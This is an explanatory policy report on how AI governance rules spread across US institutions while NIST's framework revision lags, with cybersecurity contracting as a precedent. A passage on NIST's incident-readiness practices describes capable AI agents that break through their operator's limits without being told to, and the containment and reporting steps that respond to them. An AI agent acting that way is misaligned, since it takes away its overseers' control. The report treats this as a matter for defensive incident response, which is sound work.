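# Which institution's AI rules become the US default when NIST stalls

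## What makes one institution's AI rules the default for everyone else?

Congress has put no single agency in charge of artificial intelligence (AI). A company that builds or uses AI may face a Defense Department purchasing clause, a state statute, a bank examiner's questions and a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards body. Maintaining separate practices for each is expensive, so firms have good reason to choose one set and extend it to cover the rest.

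A *de facto default* is the set of rules that most firms follow in practice, including firms that no law obliges to do so. A document with no legal force can become the default if enough companies build their procedures around it. A law that binds only forty defense suppliers is not a default, even if the penalty for breaking it is harsh.

### NIST writes, and others enforce

NIST was founded in 1901 and is part of the Department of Commerce. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) defines it as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" and describes its work with mild verbs such as "assist", "advise", "coordinate" and "cooperate". When Congress told NIST to work on cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, it also prohibited the institute from requiring any specific solution or product design. It barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies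 from using the information companies give NIST for that work to regulate anyone. Companies can therefore tell NIST about their weaknesses without giving regulators evidence.

Congress followed much the same pattern for AI. In another section of the U.S. Code, it gave NIST two years from January 2021 to work on a "voluntary risk management framework" and told it to update the framework periodically. NIST published version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organizations contributed over 18 months, and a revised version is now in progress. The framework divides the work into four functions: Govern (decide who answers for AI risk), Map (work out where a system could do harm), Measure (test it) and Manage (act on the results).

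NIST's lack of regulatory power is part of its appeal. "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," the legal analyst Thomas Leithauser told News From The States, which reported that many technology companies follow NIST's AI framework anyway. NIST also has no control over other federal agencies' standards work, according to Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System*.

A NIST document has force only when somebody else attaches a consequence to it. The clearest case is the Federal Information Processing Standards, NIST's standards for government computer systems. NIST's *Compliance FAQs* explains that a separate statute, the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), requires federal agencies and government contractors to use them. Many other firms adopt the standards voluntarily.

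Pressure to follow a set of rules can also come from something less formal than a statute. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes a 2016 blog post in which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, compared NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework with its own enforcement cases. The framework's core functions matched the lapses that the commission had alleged against companies. Although the framework was voluntary, a company that ignored it risked the kinds of lapses that the commission sues over.

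People have long asked Congress to attach consequences to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). In 2023 Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, urged senators to make federal agencies use it when they design, buy and run AI, according to Nextgov's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023). A bill published by FedScoop (2026) would tie agencies' AI purchasing to the framework. An enforcer that needs a rule but finds no current NIST text has to write one or borrow one, which gives other institutions a chance to set the default.

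### Four institutions that can compel

The Defense Department imposes rules on companies through its contracts. Its standard clauses are in the DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules, and a company must accept them to win a contract. If a contractor breaks them, the department can withhold payment, end the contract or pass the company over next time. A contractor that lies about its compliance also risks a fraud suit. The clauses don't bind a company that sells nothing to the department, either directly or through other companies.

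Intelligence agencies are buyers too, and only they can give a supplier permission to run software on their classified networks. They can refuse or withdraw that permission. NIST's authority does not extend to these networks, because the federal standards described above do not apply to "national security systems", the legal category that covers intelligence and much military computing. Outsiders see little of the rules these agencies set. The bill reported by FedScoop would require a review of national security AI practices for possible use by other agencies, which would give those practices one official route into civilian use.

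A state legislature can reach further than either, because it can bind nearly any company, in any industry, that does business with the state's residents. The state attorney general usually enforces these laws and can sue for civil penalties and court orders, and some statutes let individuals sue as well. But Congress can preempt state law on a subject, and a state's rule then loses its force no matter how many firms have adopted it.

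Bank regulators have the narrowest reach, but they monitor the institutions they oversee most closely. The main federal ones are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve. They send examiners into banks to read files and question staff. An examiner who finds a problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", which American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* describes as nonbinding but influential. Its influence comes from the regulators' formal powers over "unsafe or unsound" practices, including binding orders and fines.

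Those powers have just become harder to use against poor procedure alone. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 2, 2026, under which an unsafe or unsound practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and also, broadly, threaten or have caused material financial harm. The OCC (2026) says the rule puts such risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rulemaking but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Much of what AI rules require is process and documentation, so examiners now have less leverage over a bank with thin AI records but a sound balance sheet.

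### How a rule gets past the firms it binds

Contract flow-down is the most mechanical channel. A contract term obliges the contractor to impose the same requirement on its subcontractors, who impose it on theirs. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's program for checking contractors' security, a small machine shop that handles a missile maker's sensitive design data may need its own certificate.

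Supervisors can have a similar effect by examining banks, even without such a clause. In April 2026, the OCC issued guidance on how banks should manage their models, including how they validate products bought from vendors. A bank that licenses credit-scoring software therefore has reason to ask the vendor for test results it might not otherwise share.

Incorporation by reference requires a legislature or contracting officer to name another body's document in a law or contract. This makes the document binding without the body that wrote it having to regulate anyone. State agencies that run Medicaid, for instance, must comply with FISMA and therefore with the NIST standards behind it.

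Lawsuits, or the fear of them, can also make a framework the default. Some statutes offer a safe harbor, which is a legal defense or presumption for firms that follow a named framework. Ohio's 2018 data protection law, for example, gives a company a defense against certain claims after a data breach if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Without such a statute, a framework can still come up in a negligence case, because the court has to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done and a published framework is a convenient answer.

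The last channel is voluntary adoption by firms. A firm that must meet a strict rule for some customers may find it cheaper to run one process for all of them. After the European Union tightened its chemicals law, Dow announced that all of its production would meet the European standard, wherever the product was sold. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) takes this example from earlier work by the political scientist David Vogel.

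Flow-down and examination apply only within commercial relationships. A safe harbor can attract any firm that worries about being sued, and a company that uses a single process for all its customers extends the rule to customers who have never heard of it.

### What the theories predict for one sector's rule

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) named three pressures that make organizations grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law, from wider social expectations and from organizations that a firm depends on. Imitative pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works copy someone who seems to know. Professional pressure comes from people with the same training, who take their norms with them from job to job.

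Suppose a bank regulator writes a rule about testing AI models. On this theory, vendors that depend on banks for revenue will adopt it. Hospitals and insurers unsure how to test well may copy the big banks, and risk managers will bring the rule along when they leave banking. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, pooled the quantitative studies of the theory and found strong support for imitation but only mixed support for the coercive and professional pressures. None of those studies concerned AI rules, but the result gives some reason to think that a usable document and well-known adopters can matter as much as the power to punish. Firms may copy large or successful organizations, the most common practice, or whatever appears to have worked.

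Vogel's "California effect" relies on trade instead. Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, devoted a chapter to it, and his prime example is car emissions. As Ma and Woods (2022), in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.*, tell the story, California sought a special carve-out from the federal Clean Air Act so that it could set stricter limits than Washington's. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell in the state, and economies of scale gave them a reason to build other cars the same way. (The carve-out matters. Without it, federal law could have preempted the whole experiment.)

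The evidence for the California effect is mixed. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2012) found results consistent with it in developing countries' exports of cars and parts to countries with tougher emission standards. But in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked at what industries in American states spent on cutting pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. One possible explanation is that the first study covered goods that are sold across borders, while the second covered pollution from factories, which stay in one state. By that reasoning, a sector's AI rule would spread widely if it changes a product that the maker also sells elsewhere, but would spread little if it changes only how buyers in that sector behave.

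Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, took the argument to the global scale. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that market forces carry European rules abroad without treaties or threats, and her work stands behind many predictions that the European AI Act will shape American practice. The later article sets out five conditions:

- The jurisdiction has a large market compared with the seller's other outlets.
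- It has the expertise and the sanctions to enforce its rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay put, while capital can leave.
- The firm's product or conduct is *non-divisible*, meaning that separate versions for separate markets are illegal, technically impractical or too expensive.

Non-divisibility largely explains why a firm follows strict rules outside the market that set them, because the other four conditions only get it to obey inside that market. A merger is the extreme case. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal collapsed everywhere, although American authorities had cleared it. Working hours are the opposite case, since an employer can follow European rules in Europe and looser ones at home. Bradford reports that carmakers meet differing emission standards with different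 technologies, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Vogel's account. She also warns that a product or practice can become divisible as engineers find ways to separate what they once had to keep together.

Bradford wrote about governments that regulate markets, so her conditions fit imperfectly when applied to a government department that buys software. The market-size condition still applies fairly well. American carmakers sold almost nothing in Europe and largely ignored its rules on scrapped vehicles, while Korean and Japanese makers with large European sales adapted. A software company that earns two percent of its revenue from the Pentagon is roughly in the position of those American carmakers. Divisibility is the bigger obstacle. If the company can sell a separate government edition, Bradford's theory predicts that the Pentagon's rule will apply only to that edition.

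The default may also combine rules from more than one institution. If two regulators are each stricter on different points, a firm that cannot sell separate versions of its product may follow the stricter rule on each point. For example, it might follow a defense contract's security rules and a state's disclosure rules.

### Text, enforcement and practice

A rule can spread as text, as enforcement, or as practice inside firms, and one often spreads without the others. Text is the easiest to copy. A company can paste the AI RMF's four functions into a policy document in an afternoon. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because these look legitimate, and then "decouple" them from the actual work. This fits the studies pooled in Heugens and Lander, where conforming to what others do tended to bring symbolic benefits,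 such as reputation, rather than substantive gains in performance.

Enforcement mostly doesn't extend beyond the institutions an agency supervises. The OCC and FDIC rule explicitly covers only those institutions, so no bank examiner checks whether a retailer that borrows a bank's testing policy follows it. Practices can spread without either the written policy or enforcement. If a vendor runs extra tests to satisfy its bank customers and then runs them on every release, its other customers benefit too, even if they have never read the supervisor's letter that prompted the tests.

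A survey that asks companies whether they "use" a framework may measure only whether they have adopted its text. Similar behavior doesn't prove that a rule has spread, either. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* points out that many researchers treated similarity among organizations as a cause of diffusion when it is only a possible result. Two companies that both test their models before release may have copied the same rule, or each may have learned separately that releasing untested models is expensive.

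## Has the civilian standards body stalled, and what still rests on its texts?

NIST's main text on managing AI risk is still the one it published in January 2023. The White House asked for a revision in July 2025, but none had come to light by early December 2026. Over the same months, NIST steadily published papers on AI security and on how to test models. Of all this work, the stalled revision probably matters most to an ordinary company that uses AI.

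### A framework from 2023

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) contains few requirements. Its four functions have categories and subcategories, and each organization decides how far to apply them. The Govern function applies to the whole organization at every stage, while the other three can apply to a single system.

A hospital might buy software to flag patients who may have sepsis. Under Govern, it names the person who can switch the software off. Under Map, it works out which patients the software will be used on and what a missed case would mean for them. Under Measure, it checks how often the software misses a case and whether misses are more frequent for some groups of patients. Under Manage, it decides whether to keep the software, restrict it or drop it.

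The framework also lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful biases under control. The framework sets no pass mark for any of these. If the hospital finds that its software misses 8 percent of cases, it has to decide for itself whether that is acceptable.

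NIST finished the framework just as chatbots were becoming a mass product, and a supplement on generative AI followed in July 2024, according to NIST. The framework's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that turns a set of objectives into predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes later inventions such as agents that book travel as well as ten-year-old credit models. But the framework gives companies only general advice on how closely to supervise an agent.

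The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, requested the revision, calling on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The four functions would work just as well without those words. But fairness is one of the seven qualities, and the plan's wording, which NIST (2026) reproduced in a March briefing, leaves it unclear whether the material on bias should go too. The revision could delete only a few phrases, or it could also remove the part employers rely on to check whether hiring software favors one group of applicants.

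In that March briefing, NIST listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead". In August it said a revision was in progress. By December, more than sixteen months had passed since the White House's request, a long time if NIST only had to delete references. Either NIST is rewriting more than the White House asked for, or it has given other work priority. It has not explained the delay in its public notices.

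### Fewer people, and a testing center on its third name

NIST has had fewer people to do the work. It shed more than 700 positions between January 2025 and early 2026, according to Kevin Stine, director of its Information Technology Laboratory, in CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Stine's laboratory, which leads the work on the AI RMF, had lost about 89 people, close to a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. A spending package then before Congress would cut another $13 million from NIST's labs, which Stine called "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

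Stine said the constraints had pushed his laboratory toward a narrower set of priorities, with the administration's near the top. That may explain why some work slowed, but it doesn't explain the missing revision very well, since the administration asked for it.

Staff numbers are also an imperfect guide to output. NIST validates the encryption in products the government buys, and it cut that backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. David Hawes, the program's manager, said the progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be shorter if those people had stayed. The 30 most recent validations still took an average of 348 days.

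NIST also does AI work through a center that tests advanced models. The center began as the AI Safety Institute and had already had staff cuts when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post. That autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Federal agencies have used the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI since a presidential order in September 2026.

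The center has also had trouble announcing its own work. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit models to CAISI for testing. About a week later the press release had disappeared. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* cites a Washington Post report in which a person familiar with the decision blamed sensitivities within the White House. The administration has also kept its framework for testing models before release out of public view.

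### New work on security and testing

Much of what NIST has written about AI since then extends its cybersecurity guidance. The Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems from attack, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile is voluntary, but the consulting firm KPMG (2026) points out that regulators might use it as a benchmark for a company's diligence. The Federal Trade Commission set a precedent for this when it compared its own cases with the Cybersecurity Framework.

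Alongside the profile, NIST is writing *control overlays*. An overlay is a set of relevant controls from NIST's catalog of security controls for information systems, adapted to a particular technology. NIST plans separate overlays for predictive, generative and agentic AI. A company could use the agentic AI overlay as a checklist, which would be much more specific than anything in the AI RMF.

In May 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group in charge of this work, said she expected drafts of the profile and the predictive overlay in the summer and a draft of the agentic overlay by early fall, with final versions by 2027. According to Washington Technology, she said NIST wanted to get something out quickly "because we realize adoption is happening now". There was no sign of any of the three drafts by early December, so they all look late.

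NIST has also worked on measurement. In July 2026 it unveiled AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Earlier in the year, it circulated draft guidelines on automated testing, meant to make results more valid and easier to reproduce. Papers on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring systems after release came out around the same time.

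In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft. Uplift is the extra capability people gain from a model's help. A tester can measure it by giving two groups the same task, letting only one use the model, and comparing their results. If the task is a step toward a cyberattack, the difference gives some idea of how much the model adds to the threat.

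The most practical of the new texts is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST's CAISSI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, and mainly addresses agents that break through their operator's limits without being told to. Under these practices, a developer should prepare controls and a response team in advance, watch for unexpected activity and preserve the evidence. It should then shut the activity down, strengthen containment before restarting the agent, and notify the government. The practices build on the Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's existing guide to incident response.

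NIST (2026) followed in November with a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems that emphasizes agents. It also published a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants about AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the follow-up work includes updating the incident response guide.

Some of NIST's recent output concerns AI only marginally. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) presents general guidance on technology risk that lists super intelligence alongside topics such as privacy and supply chains. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes a preliminary draft on using AI to help apply the Cybersecurity Framework, not on controlling AI.

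The project that builds most directly on the AI RMF is a profile that would point operators of critical infrastructure to specific practices to consider when they use AI. So far it exists only as a concept note.

| Project | Latest known step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF revision | In progress, August 2026 | Not published |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Next draft apparently late |
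| Control overlays for AI | Outline, January 2026 | Predictive and agentic drafts apparently late |
| Guidelines on automated testing | Comments closed March 31, 2026 | Draft |
| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 7, 2026 | Not yet a draft |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Unveiled July 27, 2026 | Launched |
| Incident practices for AI developers | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Issued, voluntary |
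| Report on the incident workshop | Published November 2, 2026 | Final |
| Taxonomy of attacks | Comments close December 18, 2026 | Draft |
| Guidance on measuring uplift | Comments close February 22, 2027 | Draft |

### Stalled, or working on something else

Little of this work is finished. The incident practices are a short voluntary list for a small number of AI developers, and the workshop report mostly records what participants said. The security guidance that thousands of companies could build on is behind schedule. A company that designs its procedures around a draft also risks NIST changing it.

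NIST normally works through drafts, though. The AI RMF went through a concept paper, two drafts and three workshops over about 18 months. By that standard, a profile first released in December 2025 is slow but not abandoned.

There is also good evidence that NIST changed direction on purpose. The AI Action Plan names NIST in more than 25 actions. Those NIST listed in the March briefing included evaluating models, testing them for national security risks, securing data centers and detecting deepfakes. Revising the AI RMF was one item among many. CAISI's stated aims at the time were to spread AI through the economy, promote American AI abroad, track competition with China, and keep American systems secure and out of adversaries' hands. They did not include general advice on managing risk. In August, NIST (2026) took on further work through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure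 as part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up AI innovation.

On this evidence, NIST appears to have changed direction in 2026 rather than stalled overall. Whether it finishes the overlays will be a fair test of this. If NIST issues final versions in 2027, companies will have a detailed, current NIST text on AI security, and other institutions will have less reason to write their own.

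None of this helps an insurer that wants to know who should approve a new claims model, or how to check that the model treats customers fairly. For those questions, the insurer has only the 2023 framework and, if the model is generative, the 2024 supplement. Another institution therefore has more room to set the default for everyday governance than for security.

### How an old text stays the default

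An unrevised framework can remain the default for years because other documents refer to it (the *frozen-text effect*). A state law may protect companies that follow the AI RMF. A contract may require a supplier to follow it, and the supplier may have organized its internal policy around the framework's headings, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The 2023 text can stay in use without a new decision, but replacing it takes a legislature's vote, a contract amendment or a decision by senior managers, as well as a text to replace it with.

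NIST's announcement of a revision changes none of this. The institute hasn't withdrawn version 1.0, and there is no revised version to follow yet. The 2023 edition is still the latest, so a law or contract that requires the latest edition currently requires the same text as one that requires the 2023 edition.

Some rules cite a specific edition of a NIST document, so they don't change when NIST publishes a new one. Federal regulations have to do this, because under the Federal Register's rules an agency that incorporates another body's document adopts only the approved edition. Later revisions don't apply until the agency amends its regulation. An agency can also choose to keep an older edition in force. In May 2024, when NIST was about to publish a third revision of the security standard that defense contractors follow, the Defense Department told contractors to stay with the second.

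Other citations refer to whichever version is current. Ohio's data protection law measures conformity against the current version of a framework and gives companies a year to catch up after a revision. Texas's AI law refers to the most recent version of NIST's generative AI supplement. A company policy may say only that the firm follows the AI RMF, which leaves the version unspecified until a customer or a court asks. No one appears to have counted how many citations are of each kind.

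A moving citation, which follows the latest version of NIST's text, lets federal officials change a state law's terms without any vote in the state. If NIST's revision drops the material on bias, a company protected by state law for following the latest version could stop its bias checks and keep that protection, though anti-discrimination law would still apply. Where the law names the 2023 edition, the company would have to continue the checks to stay protected. A legislature that disliked the revision could amend its law to name the older text.

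Many firms might not change anything. If NIST only deletes material, a company that meets the 2023 framework will already meet the shorter one, and its existing procedures will satisfy either kind of citation. That stops being true if NIST adds the new practices companies most need, such as ones for supervising agents. In the meantime, a firm that runs agents has to get its detailed rules from another institution, though it may well still use the AI RMF's four headings to organize them.

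### A new name for the same systems

President Trump's Executive Order 14434, of September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order applies to new documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one, including a bank's credit-scoring model.

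Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects companies to see "SI" in federal materials while state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires continue to use "AI". She warns that the two terms may not mean the same thing in every legal setting. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies also mix the terms. When the Energy Department announced awards for super intelligence in science, half of the 12 projects listed by its Office of Science still used "AI".

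The new vocabulary could worsen the freeze in NIST's texts. By September 30, NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the AI RMF under its original name. NIST's newer drafts change document numbers as well as wording. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning was AI 100-2 in the 2025 edition and is SP 2400-102 in the November 2026 draft. If a contract requires the current version of AI 100-2, the parties will have to decide whether the new document, once final, is a version of it.

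The same problem would arise on a larger scale if NIST published its revision as a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework". A court would probably accept it as the successor, since the same body would have issued it for the same purpose. A cautious lawyer might still have a client keep following the 2023 text until somebody settled the question.

Congress could settle it by changing the statutory term. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of SI. But Giella reports that in early December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that from next year Congress would use the term only for models at or near that level.

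## How did government cybersecurity rules reach private companies?

Companies have dealt with federal computer-security rules since the 1980s, so cybersecurity is a useful precedent for AI. The Defense Department first tried to grade commercial products by its own criteria. Decades later, the department wrote a NIST document into its contracts, while NIST published a framework that no company had to follow. The three efforts had very different results.

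### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the Defense Department's Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book after its cover. The department reissued it as an official standard in December 1985. Evaluators used it to grade commercial products, mainly operating systems. A manufacturer submitted a product, government evaluators studied its design and tested it, and the center published a rating.

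The ratings ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to make each user log in individually, control who could open which file, and record what users did. From B1 up, the system also had to label data by sensitivity and enforce the labels itself. A user cleared for "secret" couldn't open a "top secret" file, and a program reading a top secret file couldn't copy its contents into a secret one, even if the file's owner wanted it to. A1 added few features to B3's, but the manufacturer had to verify the design with formal mathematical methods.

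The department hoped that manufacturers would build these protections into ordinary products, so that it could buy secure computers off the shelf. Few businesses wanted the higher ratings, largely because the Orange Book focused on keeping secrets. In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that companies worry more about fraud and error. Sensitivity labels do very little to meet a company's need to stop the clerk who enters an invoice from also approving the payment, or to prevent anyone from changing the ledger except through a program that keeps the books balanced.

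An evaluation could also take years, and the rating covered only one version of a product in one configuration. Microsoft got a C2 rating for Windows NT 3.5 in summer 1995, when the next version was already on sale, and the rating applied only to a computer with no network connection. The highest ratings took far more work. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a system meant to reach A1. It canceled the system in 1990 because it expected too few sales, although customers already had test copies. Even government buyers often bought unrated products when the rated ones were late or lacked features they needed.

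The C2 security rating was more successful. A 1987 federal policy required agencies to have C2-level protection on shared systems within five years ("C2 by '92"), and software companies also advertised the rating to customers outside the government. The features C2 required, including individual logins, file permissions and audit logs, are now ordinary in business software. Some of that would have happened anyway, since several shared computer systems had such features before the rating was introduced in 1983.

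The higher ratings illustrate Bradford's point about divisibility. Sun Microsystems, for example, sold a separate edition of its operating system, Trusted Solaris, to customers who needed labels, and the standard edition to everyone else. The Pentagon's criteria shaped Trusted Solaris but had little effect on the standard edition.

### Congress chooses a civilian author

The Orange Book came from the Defense Department, and for a few years it looked as if defense agencies might run civilian computer security too. In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which made the NSA director the national manager for the security of government communications and computer systems. The directive covered both classified and sensitive unclassified information. It also required the government to encourage and advise private companies.

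In October 1986, John Poindexter, the national security adviser, signed a policy that described sensitive information so broadly that it could include economic, financial and technological data. Companies that sold access to databases of published articles reported visits from officials who wanted to know who was using the databases. The White House withdrew the policy within months, but Congress was already working on a law.

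The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988, made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for writing security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. Congress renamed the bureau NIST later that year. The NSA kept responsibility for classified and most military systems, and it was supposed to give the bureau technical advice.

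In practice, the NSA had most of the expertise and money. A 1989 agreement between the two agencies gave NSA staff a formal role in reviewing NIST's work, and critics complained that it returned much of the authority Congress had taken from the NSA. NIST still wrote the civilian standards, and it kept that role when FISMA replaced most of the act in 2002.

The act bound federal agencies and the contractors who ran their systems, so it did little directly for an ordinary company's security, but it determined whose documents later contracts would cite. Congress chose the bureau although the NSA knew far more about computer security, because lawmakers and many companies didn't want an intelligence agency setting terms for civilian data.

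### A NIST text in a Pentagon contract

Military suppliers hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for missile parts. The government calls this *controlled unclassified information*, or CUI. In June 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, which sets security requirements for CUI on computers that the government doesn't own. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies, helped with that publication and with SP 800-172, a companion document with stricter requirements (MITRE, 2024).

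The second revision of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, covering matters such as who can log in, how the company trains its staff, and what it does after a break-in. The Defense Department made them binding through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause first required a shorter selection of NIST controls in 2013. In 2015 the department switched to SP 800-171, and contractors had until December 31, 2017, to comply. The clause also requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to include the same terms in subcontracts that involve the protected information.

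NIST wrote the security requirements, and the Department of Defense made them binding through a contract clause. At first, almost nobody checked whether companies complied. The department took a company's acceptance of the clause as assurance. It concedes in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) that the clause gave it no way to verify a company's security before awarding a contract.

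In 2019, more than a year after the deadline, the department's inspector general found that contractors' systems did not consistently meet the requirements. The lapses included weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), both of which could be fixed with inexpensive, familiar measures.

In 2020, the department told contractors to score themselves against SP 800-171 and post the result in a department database, starting on November 30. It also launched CMMC, the certification program that Congress had asked for in the annual defense bill. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, traces the program's history. The first version had five levels. For companies that held CUI, it added 20 department practices to NIST's 110.

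Contractors objected to the complexity and cost, and in November 2021 the department cut the program to three levels and dropped its own additions to NIST's requirements. Level 1 covers less sensitive contract information and has 15 basic requirements from the government-wide purchasing rules. Level 2 has NIST's 110 requirements. Level 3 adds 24 of the 35 requirements in SP 800-172.

That retreat is probably the clearest evidence in this history that NIST writes the default. The Defense Department had the legal power, the money and a mandate from Congress, but it still ended up choosing from NIST's lists. The older clause already required contractors to meet everything the department kept at Level 2, which made the requirements it had added hard to defend. NIST has no comparable finished list for AI, so an AI extension of CMMC would have to get its requirements elsewhere.

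### Scoring a machine shop

The department's scoring method starts every company at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each requirement the company doesn't meet, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203. A company without a written security plan can't get a score.

Take a machine shop that wants a contract requiring Level 2, and suppose that it meets everything except four requirements.

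| Gap | Points lost | Running score | Can the shop fix it after the award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multifactor login | 5 | 105 | No |
| No scans for known vulnerabilities | 5 | 100 | No |
| Encrypts CUI, but with a product the government hasn't validated | 3 | 97 | Yes |
| Screens don't lock when idle | 1 | 96 | Yes |

A company with gaps can get a *conditional* status if it scores at least 88 out of 110, or 80 percent, and closes the gaps within 180 days. The shop's score of 96 is high enough, but the program also limits which gaps a company may leave for later. In general, only one-point requirements can wait, with an exception for encryption that works but lacks validation. The shop therefore has to introduce multifactor login and start scanning before it can win the contract.

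Once it has done both, its score rises to 106 and it can take the contract on conditional status. It then has 180 days to replace the encryption product and set the screens to lock. A buyer can't learn much from the total alone, because a different shop that lacked 22 one-point requirements would score only 88 but could get conditional status immediately, provided none of the 22 was on a short list of exceptions.

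Suppose the first shop sends parts out for plating and emails the plating company a controlled drawing. The plating company's own systems now hold CUI, so it has to meet the same 110 requirements, post its own assessment and have an official affirm each year that it still complies. The shop's 106 doesn't count toward the plating company's assessment. If the plating company never receives protected information, or handles it only on the shop's system, it needs no assessment.

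The shop has to arrange all this with little help. The Department of Defense says its database won't show the shop the plating company's status, and suggests that subcontractors can share a screenshot if they choose. The department has no contract with the plating company, so it relies on the shop to pass the terms on.

### How far the contract clause travels

The department doesn't know how many companies its rule reaches. GAO puts the number of defense suppliers at about 200,000. In its 2025 rule, the department estimated that the rule would affect 337,968 entities, but most of that number is based on assumptions. The estimate starts with 28,164 companies that win contracts in a year, then assumes two bidders for each contract and five subcontractors for each bidder. Subcontractors make up five-sixths of the total, and the department doesn't track them.

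Flow-down has extended the rule beyond arms makers to universities that do military research. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the universities' technology association asked the department for more flexible requirements.

Two features of the rule keep it from spreading much further. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt, so a company doesn't need a certificate to sell the Pentagon the same office software it sells everyone else. Those products are the most likely to carry a defense requirement into civilian offices. A contractor can also choose which of its systems will handle CUI, and the assessment covers those systems. Many contractors put defense work on a small separate network, called an *enclave*, and run the rest of the business as before.

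The clause therefore reaches companies far down a supply chain without necessarily changing much inside each one. Bradford's theory predicts roughly this result when a firm can apply a practice to only part of its business.

### When a wrong score becomes fraud

For years the main threat to a contractor with poor security came from the Justice Department. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid. An employee who knows about the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. In October 2021 the Justice Department announced it would use the act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

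Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity. Penn State University paid $1.25 million in 2024. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million.

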